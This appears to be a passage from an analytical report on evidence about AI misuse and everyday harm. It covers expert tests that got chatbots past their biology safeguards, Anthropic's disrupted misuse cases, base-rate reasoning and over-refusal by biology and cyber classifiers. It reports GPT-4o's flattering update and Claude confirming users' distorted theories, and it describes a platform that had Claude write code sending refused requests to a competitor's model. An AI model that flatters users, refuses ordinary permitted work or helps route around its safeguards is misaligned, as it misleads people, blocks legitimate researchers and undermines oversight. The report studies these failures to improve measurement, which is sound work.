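Anthropic, Google and OpenAI said the conversations didn't contain enough detail for someone to cause harm. Google's biologists judged that Esvelt's conversations with Gemini contained only public, harmless information. OpenAI said the pollen example didn't meaningfully increase anyone's ability to do harm. Alexandra Sanderford, a safety leader at Anthropic, distinguished plausible text from what someone would need to act.

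Google also said that its newest models would refuse the "more serious" requests, including the one for the virus. This suggests that Google saw some risk in answering them, but it doesn't contradict the company's claim that the answers were harmless. A developer may block something as a precaution, and Anthropic says it accepts some over-refusal in biology for this reason.

The two sides are mostly arguing about different steps, so both could be right about most of the examples. The experts showed that someone could get past the safeguards and receive answers that specialists found worrying. The companies' reply is about whether a person could act on those answers or could have found the same information elsewhere.

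AI may add something even when the information is public, because someone may need hours or years of training to find the relevant papers, reject the bad advice and put the rest in order. Comparing people who have AI with people who have web search would measure how much the AI adds. Hong and colleagues' trial gives some support to the companies' position in the case of novices using older models, but it didn't cover planning an attack or adapting a toxin, and it included no experts.

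An expert's conversation can also exaggerate how useful a chatbot would be to a novice, because the expert knows what to ask and when to press for more. Readers don't know how many unremarkable conversations the experts had before the ones they shared. They also can't check the technical details, which the newspaper withheld for good reason.

The newspaper asked seven other experts to read the conversations. Jens Kuhn, who has worked in a high-security laboratory, thought the logistical advice could help skilled biologists refine an attack, because they may find it harder to turn a virus into a weapon than to make it. Gustavo Palacios, a virologist at Mount Sinai in New York, doubted that an amateur could build a virus but worried about experienced people using AI.

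The disagreement will be hard to resolve while each side relies on its own experts. In a better test, independent assessors could compare a chatbot's answers with the best material that people similar to a particular kind of attacker found by searching. They would estimate how much each would help that attacker, without knowing which came from the chatbot. This would still rely on opinion, but the assessors would not be judging the chatbot's answers on their own.

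### What people have asked ChatGPT

The Wall Street Journal reported in July 2026 that hundreds of people around the world had asked ChatGPT how to make poisons and biological weapons. OpenAI said that most of the requests were about poisons (Pearl, 2026, *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons*). Some articles described these conversations alongside Cisco's tests, but the two are unrelated.

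Some users got step-by-step answers that OpenAI employees considered simple enough for a high-school biology student to follow. Experts in biology and counterterrorism later reviewed conversations and found some answers "deadly accurate", in the words of CybersecAsia's *Investigative report reveals upgraded AI chatbot provided biological weapons instructions* (2026). This is useful evidence about accuracy, but a user might not be able to carry out accurate instructions, or might have found them in a book anyway. Pearl's article suggests that reliable books are probably still more dangerous than AI models.

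Antena 3's *Chatboții AI știu să creeze arme biologice letale*, a Romanian summary of the investigation, describes a user who got detailed instructions for making the poison ricin and then said they planned to kill their parents. OpenAI suspended the account but didn't tell the authorities. The suspension couldn't stop the user from acting on the instructions they already had.

The intent of most of the other users is unknown. According to Realitatea's *ChatGPT, în centrul unui scandal uriaș*, the Journal said it was unclear whether people were trying to make weapons or just testing the chatbot's limits. People also sent similar requests to Claude, Gemini and Grok.

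OpenAI replied that it trains its models to refuse harmful requests, tests them before release and uses systems that detect attempts to get dangerous biological information, according to DonanımHaber's *ChatGPT, yüzlerce kullanıcıya biyolojik silah tarifi verdi*. The Journal's examples don't show how often those measures work, because they include failures that came to light but not the number of refusals.

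The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* reports that executives also told staff the models shouldn't refuse too often, because that would block health researchers. It adds that OpenAI lowered GPT-5's risk rating in autumn 2025 even though employees kept finding problematic answers. Refusing too often does harm legitimate researchers, so wanting fewer refusals isn't evidence of carelessness. Whether OpenAI struck the right balance depends on how many researchers it would have blocked and how much the dangerous answers helped, and the reports don't give either figure.

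In at least one alleged plot, a suspect used AI. In August 2025, police in the Indian state of Gujarat arrested a doctor whom they accused of planning an attack for the Islamic State group and trying to extract ricin. The lead investigator told The New York Times that the doctor had sought advice from ChatGPT and Google's AI-powered search. OpenAI replied that, based on public reports, he had looked for information already available online. The case doesn't show that these systems made him more capable.

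### Anthropic's five biology cases

Anthropic's September 2026 report is a more detailed record of possible misuse. It covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Five of them involved biological research that could support weapons development:

| Research | What the safeguards did | What Claude contributed |
|---|---|---|
| Making the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity | Blocked the initial requests for help with a grant application | Later edited research documents |
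| Adapting bird flu to mammals | Kept the researcher to two of Anthropic's weaker models | Helped with data analysis, study design and writing |
| Studying how viruses related to smallpox evade immunity | Allowed the requests | Drafted a complete grant application in about an hour |
| Cataloguing and optimising venom molecules | Mostly allowed the work | Helped develop the catalogue and the optimisation software |
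| Redesigning toxins for a national programme | Mostly allowed the work | Helped with the research and with deliberately vague progress reports |

All five projects could also have had legitimate uses. The bird flu research might help scientists recognise a dangerous natural strain, and the venom project explicitly aimed to develop painkillers and other medicines. Anthropic doesn't claim that the scientists intended harm. It became suspicious partly because of their institutions and the ways they hid their location, identity or purpose.

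Others have described the cases more strongly. Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who reviewed the report before publication, called them examples of "state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using AI, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. Engadget's *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research* also says the models were used to develop biological weapons. The published evidence supports the narrower claim that the research could contribute to such weapons. Anthropic withheld the names of the countries and institutions, so outsiders can't easily investigate further.

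The amount of uplift is also uncertain. Anthropic estimates that the bird flu researcher got limited help, mainly clerical support with data and some planning. This is plausible given the age of the models, but Anthropic was judging its own product and had no comparison group. Drafting a grant application in an hour, for example, could save a scientist a lot of time without helping them do any experiment they couldn't already do.

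For other kinds of misuse, the records cover more of the steps between an AI's answer and real-world harm. A group in Yemen used Claude to develop guidance software for weapons and test-fired a rocket. The test apparently failed, and within hours the group was asking Claude why. In another case, a suspected affiliate of the criminal group ShinyHunters took login tokens covering more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. The theft clearly caused harm, but investigators still have to estimate how much the criminals would have stolen without AI.

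### Why detected cases are not a rate

To calculate how common misuse is, researchers need to know how many real cases there were, over what period and among how many users or conversations. A company's count of detected cases gives them none of these reliably. The number of real cases depends on two further figures:

$$\text{real cases} = \frac{\text{detected cases} \times \text{share of them that are genuine}}{\text{share of genuine cases detected}}$$

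Suppose a company detects 300 suspicious accounts. If 5% of them belong to people who mean harm, and the company catches 90% of such people, then about 17 users mean harm in total. If 90% of the accounts belong to such people, but the company catches only 5% of them, the total is 5,400. These percentages are invented, and the public doesn't know the real ones for ChatGPT's "hundreds" of users.

Detected cases also aren't a random sample, because an obvious request for a weapon is easier to catch than a scientific project spread over many conversations. According to Engadget, Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told the newspaper that suspects don't announce their plans like comic-book villains. Some of the people in Anthropic's report used services that don't retain conversations, which makes their activity harder to investigate. A company's records could therefore include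 many careless users but few of the most capable attackers.

Anthropic says its published cases "aren't typical misuse" because it chose the most notable and novel examples. For comparison, it searched 30 days of activity linked to hostile states' institutions and found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. This count is closer to a rate because it covers a fixed period. But the report doesn't give the number of worrying projects, and the search could cover only activity that Anthropic had linked to those institutions.

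Changes in the number of bans are just as hard to interpret. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It found them through automated safeguards and its own investigations. If the number doubled next year, misuse might have doubled, or the company might have hired more investigators. The reports on ChatGPT give different periods for the requests. Pearl places them in summer 2025, The Decoder says they have come in since that summer, and Realitatea mentions conversations from early 2026.

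Developers could ask trained reviewers to examine a random sample of conversations, with suitable privacy protection, and could publish the number examined. Misuse may be too rare for a random sample to find much, so developers could also test their monitoring directly. Red teamers could imitate known attackers from ordinary-looking accounts, and the company could report what share of these accounts its staff detected, how long detection took and how much help the testers had received by then. Many tests can't provide this information because the developer turns off account bans for the testers, as OpenAI did for AISI.

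Legal reporting requirements might also help. US federal law doesn't require AI companies to report people who ask about weapons. A bill introduced in June 2026, the AI Incident Reporting Act, would require developers of the most advanced AI models to report dangerous capabilities and safety incidents within seven days, according to CybersecAsia. Consistent rules would make companies' figures easier to compare, but the figures would still cover only what the companies noticed.

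### What real cases add to red teaming

Records of misuse can show what people do after a safeguard stops them. In the chikungunya case, the platform that connected the researchers to Claude began using a competitor's model for requests that Claude would refuse. Claude wrote much of the code for this change, after the developers presented the work as a way to reduce over-refusal. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days. A red team testing Claude alone would have counted the original refusals as successes, even though the researchers may have got their answers elsewhere.

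Real cases also include requests that testers might not think to try. The scientists in Anthropic's report wanted help with funding applications, data analysis and progress reports, which don't look much like requests for a weapon recipe. In three of the five cases, the scientists mostly didn't need a jailbreak, because Anthropic had designed its classifier to keep known weapons away from novices, not to stop experts from researching new molecules. Testers who only try to get past that classifier won't learn much about this kind of use.

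Sometimes the harm isn't visible in any single conversation. In another of Anthropic's cases, the operators of a network of dating apps used Claude to run more than 4,700 fake personalities, which talked to at least 25,000 people over two weeks. Claude's instructions looked like those for an ordinary role-playing app, and no single exchange showed that the operators were deceiving people for money. A judge scoring the replies one at a time would probably have passed nearly all of them.

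Red teamers can use these cases to write better threat models. For example, they could ask testers to complete a harmless research project without revealing its purpose, dividing the work among several accounts and two companies' models. The developer could then measure how much of the project the testers finished before anyone noticed, and compare that with what a similar team achieved without AI.

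## What red teaming misses about everyday use, and how to measure it

Most people use chatbots for ordinary reasons, such as to get help with an essay or find out whether a rash is serious. Red teamers instead choose prompts because they are extreme, so the attack success rate, whether high or low, doesn't show how often ordinary users get a harmful answer.

### Why attack prompts are a poor sample of real use

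The failure rate in real use depends on how common each kind of request is:

$$\text{failure rate in use} = \sum_k w_k \times p_k$$

Here *w* is the share of real requests that are of kind *k*, and *p* is the chance that the system answers such a request badly. A red team working on weapons estimates *p* for a few kinds of request that have a tiny *w*. In this invented example, two systems fail only on the kinds of request shown:

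| Kind of request | Share of real requests | System A fails | System B fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resembles the red team's attacks | 0.001% | 60% | 0% |
| Health question | 5% | 0.1% | 2% |
| Harmful answers per million requests | | 56 | 1,000 |

System B would do better than System A in any comparison based on the attacks, but it gives about 18 times as many harmful answers. System A might still be more dangerous, because six of its 56 harmful answers are to requests like the attacks, and one of those could do more harm than all the bad health advice. The attack success rates alone aren't enough to tell which system is more dangerous.

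Kaur makes a similar argument about clean results. A model that fails only on requests that are rare in the test but make up most of real use would usually pass the test and then fail most of its users.

To see how closely test requests resemble real ones, Kaur compared AdvBench and another collection of harmful requests, HarmBench, with 9,089 real queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of conversations between people and chatbots. One measure of similarity counts shared words and gives more weight to unusual ones. The other uses a small language model to turn each request into a list of numbers, so that requests with similar meanings get similar lists.

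| | Shared words | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity within the attack collections | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| Similarity between the attack collections and real queries | 0.057 | 0.055 |

A higher number means more similar, so the attack requests are more than three times as similar to one another as they are to real queries. Two other statistical measures confirmed that the attack requests differ from real queries. AdvBench and HarmBench were also about as far from each other as either was from real use, so testers can't assume that using both covers what people ask.

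These numbers support a fairly modest conclusion, because requests on any narrow subject, such as cake recipes, would probably resemble one another more than they resemble the full range of things people ask a chatbot. It would help to know how similar the real queries are to one another, since that number could be low too. Similar wording also isn't the same as similar risk, because two requests with no words in common can expose the same weakness.

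Kaur also stresses that the real queries represent ordinary use, so the comparison doesn't show how closely the two test collections resemble what real attackers type. They may resemble it well, as their designers intended. Nobody outside the companies can easily check, because no large public collection of real attacks seems to exist. Kaur thinks building one should take priority over enlarging the existing test collections.

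### The flattering update to GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered people and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

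OpenAI had run several checks before the launch:

| Check | What it covered | Result for this update |
|---|---|---|
| Automated evaluations | Maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mainly harm by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | No failure serious enough to block the launch |
| Hands-on testing by staff | Whether the model seemed helpful and respectful | Some testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off |
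| A/B test, in which a small group of users got the new version | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers, and patterns of use | Users seemed to like it |

Red teaming is missing from the table because OpenAI describes it as a step for frontier models and risky new product features. This release updated the personality of an existing model, and OpenAI expected the change to be fairly subtle. OpenAI decided how much adversarial testing a release needed partly by how dangerous it expected the release to be, and it misjudged this one. So the episode isn't a clear case of red teamers looking for a problem and missing it.

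The sycophancy probably came from a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial. During training, a model learns to produce responses that score well on a mixture of reward signals. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. People sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them, so training on their ratings probably made the problem worse.

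This also helps explain why the A/B test was reassuring. OpenAI had trained the model partly to earn thumbs-up ratings, then used such ratings as part of the evidence that the new version was better. A model that had learned to please people even when that was bad for them would do well on such a test. Most bad answers annoy the person who gets them, but flattery can harm someone who enjoys it. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI says it put too much weight on short-term feedback and didn't fully account for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

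No test measured sycophancy before the launch, although OpenAI's written rules for its models discouraged it and staff had been discussing the risk for some time. Its researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance, but their work wasn't yet part of the launch process. Nobody had told the hands-on testers to look for flattery, and some of them were more concerned about changes in the model's tone and style. OpenAI weighed good test results against a few people's vague unease, launched the update, and later called this "the wrong call".

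OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. By Sunday, early usage and feedback had convinced the company that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI responded quickly, but it had effectively tested the new version on its users, and it hasn't published an estimate of how many of them the flattery harmed.

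OpenAI said afterwards that it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process and let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch, even when the evidence is a tester's impression and the A/B results look good. It also planned to let some volunteers try certain updates early. The promise to act on impressions is the most useful, because testers can notice problems that nobody has thought to measure, whereas a sycophancy test would only catch a repeat of this failure. It will also be the hardest to keep, because testers often feel that something is slightly off and the company can't cancel a launch every time.

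### When safeguards get in the way

Ordinary users can also suffer from over-refusal. When attackers are rare, nearly everyone a classifier blocks may be innocent. Suppose people send a million biology questions, ten of them from someone who wants to cause harm. A classifier that catches 95% of the harmful questions and wrongly blocks 1% of the others will stop nine or ten harmful questions and about 10,000 harmless ones. This could still be worthwhile if the harm is severe enough, but a report that gives only the 95% figure doesn't show how many harmless questions were blocked.

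Anthropic openly accepted this trade-off when it launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked (*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026). Blocked questions went to a less capable model instead, which Anthropic calls a fallback. The company expected this to frustrate legitimate users but thought misuse could be catastrophic. Waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the whole release by weeks or months.

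In August 2026, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in detail, consulted experts inside and outside the company, and retrained it. In Anthropic's tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85%. Users should now get many more direct answers about symptoms, lab results and schoolwork. Virology, toxicology and molecular design still trigger a fallback, so according to Anthropic the model wasn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. The company has since introduced a verification programme that gives life scientists more permissive versions of its models.

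A fallback does less damage than a refusal because the user still gets an answer. Anthropic's defence is reasonable within limits, since a biologist who gets the weaker model is no worse off than if the company had delayed Fable 5. But the 85% figure is hard to interpret without the number of fallbacks before the change. It also covers all biology fallbacks, including those Anthropic considers correct, so it doesn't measure how many harmless questions the classifier still blocks.

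The cybersecurity figures have a different problem. When Anthropic added a new cyber classifier to Fable 5, it acknowledged in *Redeploying Fable 5* that the classifier would flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. *Made with Fable 5.1* later announced 60% fewer false positives in cybersecurity. Part of that reduction came from a policy change, since the new model is allowed to help people find software vulnerabilities, though not exploit them. The new policy may well be better, but it means the 60% isn't purely a measure of how much the classifier improved at telling harmless requests from harmful ones.

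Over-refusal also affects evaluators. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations couldn't fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some test prompts or sent them to Claude Opus 4.8. On the ProgramBench benchmark, the fallback rate was 100%. Someone who chooses a model by its published scores could easily end up using a weaker one for their own work. Fortune (2026) reports that Nathan Lambert, who researches open models, publicly complained that Anthropic had withdrawn access to cutting-edge models for his work "in an under the table fashion".

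An average refusal rate can hide a burden that falls mostly on one group. The final version of Anthropic's constitutional classifiers refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic. Suppose that biologists send 0.1% of all requests and receive half of those refusals. The classifier would then refuse a quarter of biologists' requests, even though the overall rate was still 0.05%. Developers should therefore publish refusal rates for the groups most likely to run into a safeguard, alongside the overall rate.

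Tests designed to detect over-refusal have the same weakness as attack collections. XSTest, one of the eight test collections that Kaur examined, includes 250 safe prompts chosen because they sound dangerous, such as questions about how to "kill" a computer program. A model that refuses 10% of these prompts is too cautious in places, but that figure doesn't measure how often it refuses ordinary users.

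#### Did Claude block disease researchers during an outbreak?

The Next Web reported in July 2026 that Claude's restrictions had blocked researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) who were working with information about a pathogen during a hantavirus outbreak. If the report is accurate, it would be an example of a safeguard against biological weapons impeding the response to a disease. But the article covers the incident in one sentence and doesn't specify which model the researchers used, what they asked or whether the block delayed anything. The Decoder's summary of the Wall Street Journal investigation that prompted the article doesn't mention the incident.

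There was an outbreak, and *As hantavirus outbreak unfolds, the CDC is missing in action, experts say* (Stobbe, 2026) covered cases on a cruise ship in May. But the CDC belongs to the Department of Health and Human Services, which had shut its employees out of Claude by mid-April. NOTUS's *HHS Tells Employees to Stop Using Anthropic’s Claude* reports that the department acted after President Trump declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk". ChatGPT and Gemini remained available, according to Fierce Biotech's *HHS bans Claude AI tool as Trump seeks full government blacklisting*.

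CDC researchers might have reached Claude some other way, or the department might have restored access by May. Somebody might also have confused a government ban with a refusal by the model. Fable 5's near-total block on biology can't explain an incident in May, because Anthropic didn't release that model until June. The claim is plausible, given how the classifiers work, but there is too little public evidence to cite it as an established case of over-refusal. Fable 5's launch is much better evidence, since Anthropic describes the problem itself.

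### What red teamers learn by playing ordinary users

Red teaming can still reveal problems in everyday use, because testers don't have to pose as malicious users. Microsoft's red team found gender bias by asking for pictures of "a boss" and "a secretary", and testers noticed GPT-4o imitating users' voices, a defect that could affect anyone.

A red team could have found the flattery in April 2025 with little effort. One tester might play someone who has stopped taking psychiatric medication, feels wonderful and wants to be told that this was a good idea. Because sycophancy is a matter of degree, the tester holds 50 such conversations with the new version and 50 with the old one for comparison. Other people then read the conversations without knowing which version produced them. If the new version endorses the decision in 18 conversations and the old one in four, the update has almost certainly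 made the model more sycophantic in this situation.

These numbers are invented, but a result like this would have given OpenAI more than a tester's unease to weigh against good A/B test results. It would also have provided an estimate of *p*, the chance of a harmful response, in a situation that real users get into, though not of how many users get into it.

Testers studying everyday use should test the whole product. OpenAI found that ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations sometimes made the effects of sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence that this was true in general. A tester who sends single prompts to the model through an API would miss any such effect. They would also miss any effects of voice, of notifications that bring people back to the app, and of whatever an operator has added to the model's instructions.

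Testers still can't reproduce some harms. Someone who pretends to be lonely for an afternoon won't become dependent on a chatbot, as a real user might over six months. Testers also tend to describe an invented problem more clearly than a worried person would describe a real one. The medical trial discussed below found that this can make a system look considerably safer than it is.

### Counting problems in real conversations

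Developers can find out how common a situation is by looking at what people type. Because the conversations are private, developers usually have a model label them and publish only totals. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, published by OpenAI in October 2025, gives estimates of this kind for emotional distress. OpenAI's staff first wrote detailed descriptions of what would count as a sign of each problem, with help from mental health experts.

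| Sign in the conversation | Share of users in a week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Unusually strong emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

The suicide figure for messages also includes less explicit signs and suicidal thoughts, so the two columns don't count exactly the same thing. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.15% is about 1.2 million people a week. Red teaming could not have produced that number. It shows that a situation can be very rare as a share of use and still involve a large number of people.

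The 1.2 million figure doesn't show that ChatGPT harmed that many people. Many of them would have had suicidal thoughts anyway, and some may have got useful help. To estimate harm, OpenAI would also need to know how often the model responds badly in these conversations and what happens to the people afterwards.

The same publication reports that on a set of difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, the updated GPT-5 behaved as OpenAI wanted 91% of the time, compared with 77% for the earlier version. OpenAI chose those conversations because they were hard, so the 9% failure rate can't be used to estimate how many of the 1.2 million people counted in ordinary use get a bad response each week. Multiplying the two gives 108,000, but the true number could be far lower.

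Because these conversations are rare, false positives could inflate the count, just as they can inflate the success rate against a well-guarded system. OpenAI warns that small differences in how it measures such rare conversations can change its figures significantly. Outsiders can't see the conversations, so they can't check the labels.

Anthropic has used the same approach to look for a subtler harm. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined about 1.5 million conversations with Claude for "disempowerment", in which an AI system leaves people with a less accurate view of reality, makes value judgements for them, or leads them to act against their own values. A model rated each conversation's potential for each of these, from none to severe.

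| Severe potential for | Roughly one conversation in |
|---|---|
| Distorting the user's view of reality | 1,300 |
| Distorting the user's value judgements | 2,100 |
| Distorting the user's actions | 6,000 |

In a typical case of the first kind, someone proposes an elaborate theory about their life and Claude enthusiastically confirms it. Users tended to rate conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm more favourably than others. This fits what happened with GPT-4o and is further evidence that developers can't detect this kind of harm by asking people whether they liked the answer.

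These figures measure potential harm, because the researchers could see what Claude wrote but usually couldn't see whether the person believed it or acted on it. Someone who asks Claude to draft a message to their partner may send it unchanged, rewrite it or decide not to send it, and the researchers couldn't tell which from the records. The study also covers only one company's users, who may differ from other people. And the figures might not include a person who slowly comes to rely on Claude over hundreds of conversations that each look harmless.

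Usage analysis normally comes too late for the first people affected, because a developer can't count a new model's failures in real use until people have used it. OpenAI's work on simulating deployment, described earlier, attempts to estimate those failures before release. Its main weakness for measuring everyday harm is that a record of someone's conversation with an old model can't show how that person would have reacted to the new one.

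### Giving the system to real people

A randomised trial can show what happens to people after they read a model's answers. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean and colleagues (2026) report a trial on medical advice. They gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of medical situations and asked what might be wrong and what to do about it, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance. Doctors had written the ten situations and agreed on the right answers. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, such as a search engine.

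| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| The models on their own, average | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |
| People using their normal methods | At least as good as people using the models | About the same as people using the models |

The models clearly had the medical knowledge, but people couldn't get it from them. Some left out important symptoms, and others were given the right condition along with wrong ones and couldn't tell which to believe. None of this involves a refusal, a jailbreak or even necessarily a bad answer, so a judge scoring the model's replies one at a time could miss most of it. Hong and colleagues found something similar in the laboratory trial with novices, where models that did very well on written biology tests made little clear difference to what people could do.

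Bean and colleagues also had language models play the patients, which is much cheaper than recruiting people. The simulated patients did better than the real ones, and their results were a poor guide to where real people would fail. A simulated user states the symptoms in full and follows the advice sensibly, which many real users don't do. Automated red teaming of ordinary harms could therefore miss failures that occur with real users.

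One limit of the trial is that nobody in it was actually ill. A person with chest pain might pay more attention than someone paid to imagine it, or might be too frightened to think clearly. The three models also date from 2024, and newer ones may respond with better questions, so applying the percentages to current products would require another trial. Finally, the researchers chose the ten situations, so the trial shows how people fare in them but not how many people consult a chatbot about them.

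Trials are also poor at finding rare harms because, like a set of a few hundred test requests, they cover too few cases. A larger trial would be expensive, and researchers would have to stop it if they had good reason to expect someone to get hurt.

### Watching people use the product

Field testing gives people more freedom than a trial like this one, in which they work through an assigned medical case with a right answer. In a field test, people use an application for its normal purpose, and the organiser then examines the conversations and asks them about the experience.

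In NIST's ARIA pilot, the television chatbot got a worse risk score in field testing than in red teaming. One possible reason, which the scores don't establish, is that red teamers concentrated on getting the chatbot to reveal spoilers, while ordinary viewers also noticed when it withheld things it was allowed to tell them.

NIST's field testers knew they were taking part in an evaluation, and little depended on whether a chatbot spoiled a television series. People behave differently when they are worried about money or want reassurance about their marriage. A short session also can't reveal problems that take months to develop, and the pilot was too small to provide evidence about uncommon ones. Opinions gathered afterwards can mislead because someone who enjoyed being flattered may report a very good experience, a problem OpenAI discovered in April 2025.

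Developers could reduce some of these problems when they release an update. They already give new versions to a small group of users first, so they could invite some of those users to join a study, randomly assign them the old or new version for several weeks, and ask about more than satisfaction. To measure sycophancy, they might ask whether participants had made a decision they later regretted, or check whether participants' beliefs about a factual subject had become more accurate. Participants may not be typical users, though, and users in the most trouble are probably the least likely to fill in a questionnaire.

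### Combining the evidence on one everyday harm

Because each method covers a different part of the calculation, a developer that wants a number for an everyday harm has to use several. Take the person who has stopped taking their medication. These figures are all invented:

| What the developer needs to know | Where it could come from | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| How many conversations a week are about having stopped medication | Usage analysis | 50,000 |
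| How often the model endorses the decision | A labelled random sample of those conversations | 10% |
| How many more people stay off the medication because of the endorsement | A trial or follow-up study | 5% |

Multiplying the three numbers gives 250 people a week. Red teamers don't supply any of these numbers, but without their work the developer might never have thought to look for these conversations. Red teamers can also rerun the same script on the next version before anyone else uses it. If the endorsements jump from four in 50 to 18 in 50, the developer can delay the launch without waiting for the other estimates.

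The third number is the hardest to get. No ethics committee would let researchers encourage ill people to stop taking medicine, so researchers would have to study a safer decision instead, or compare what happened to people who had already received different answers. The second approach is weaker because people whose decision the model endorsed may have pressed for that answer, and might have stayed off the medication whatever answer they got. If the true figure were 1% rather than 5%, the total would be 50 people instead of 250.

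Only the developer has the conversations needed for the first two numbers. An outside auditor could still define harmful endorsement, label a few hundred conversations with the users' consent, and check how often the developer's labelling model gives the same labels. Someone with no commercial interest in the product would then have tested the figures that the rest of the analysis depends on.
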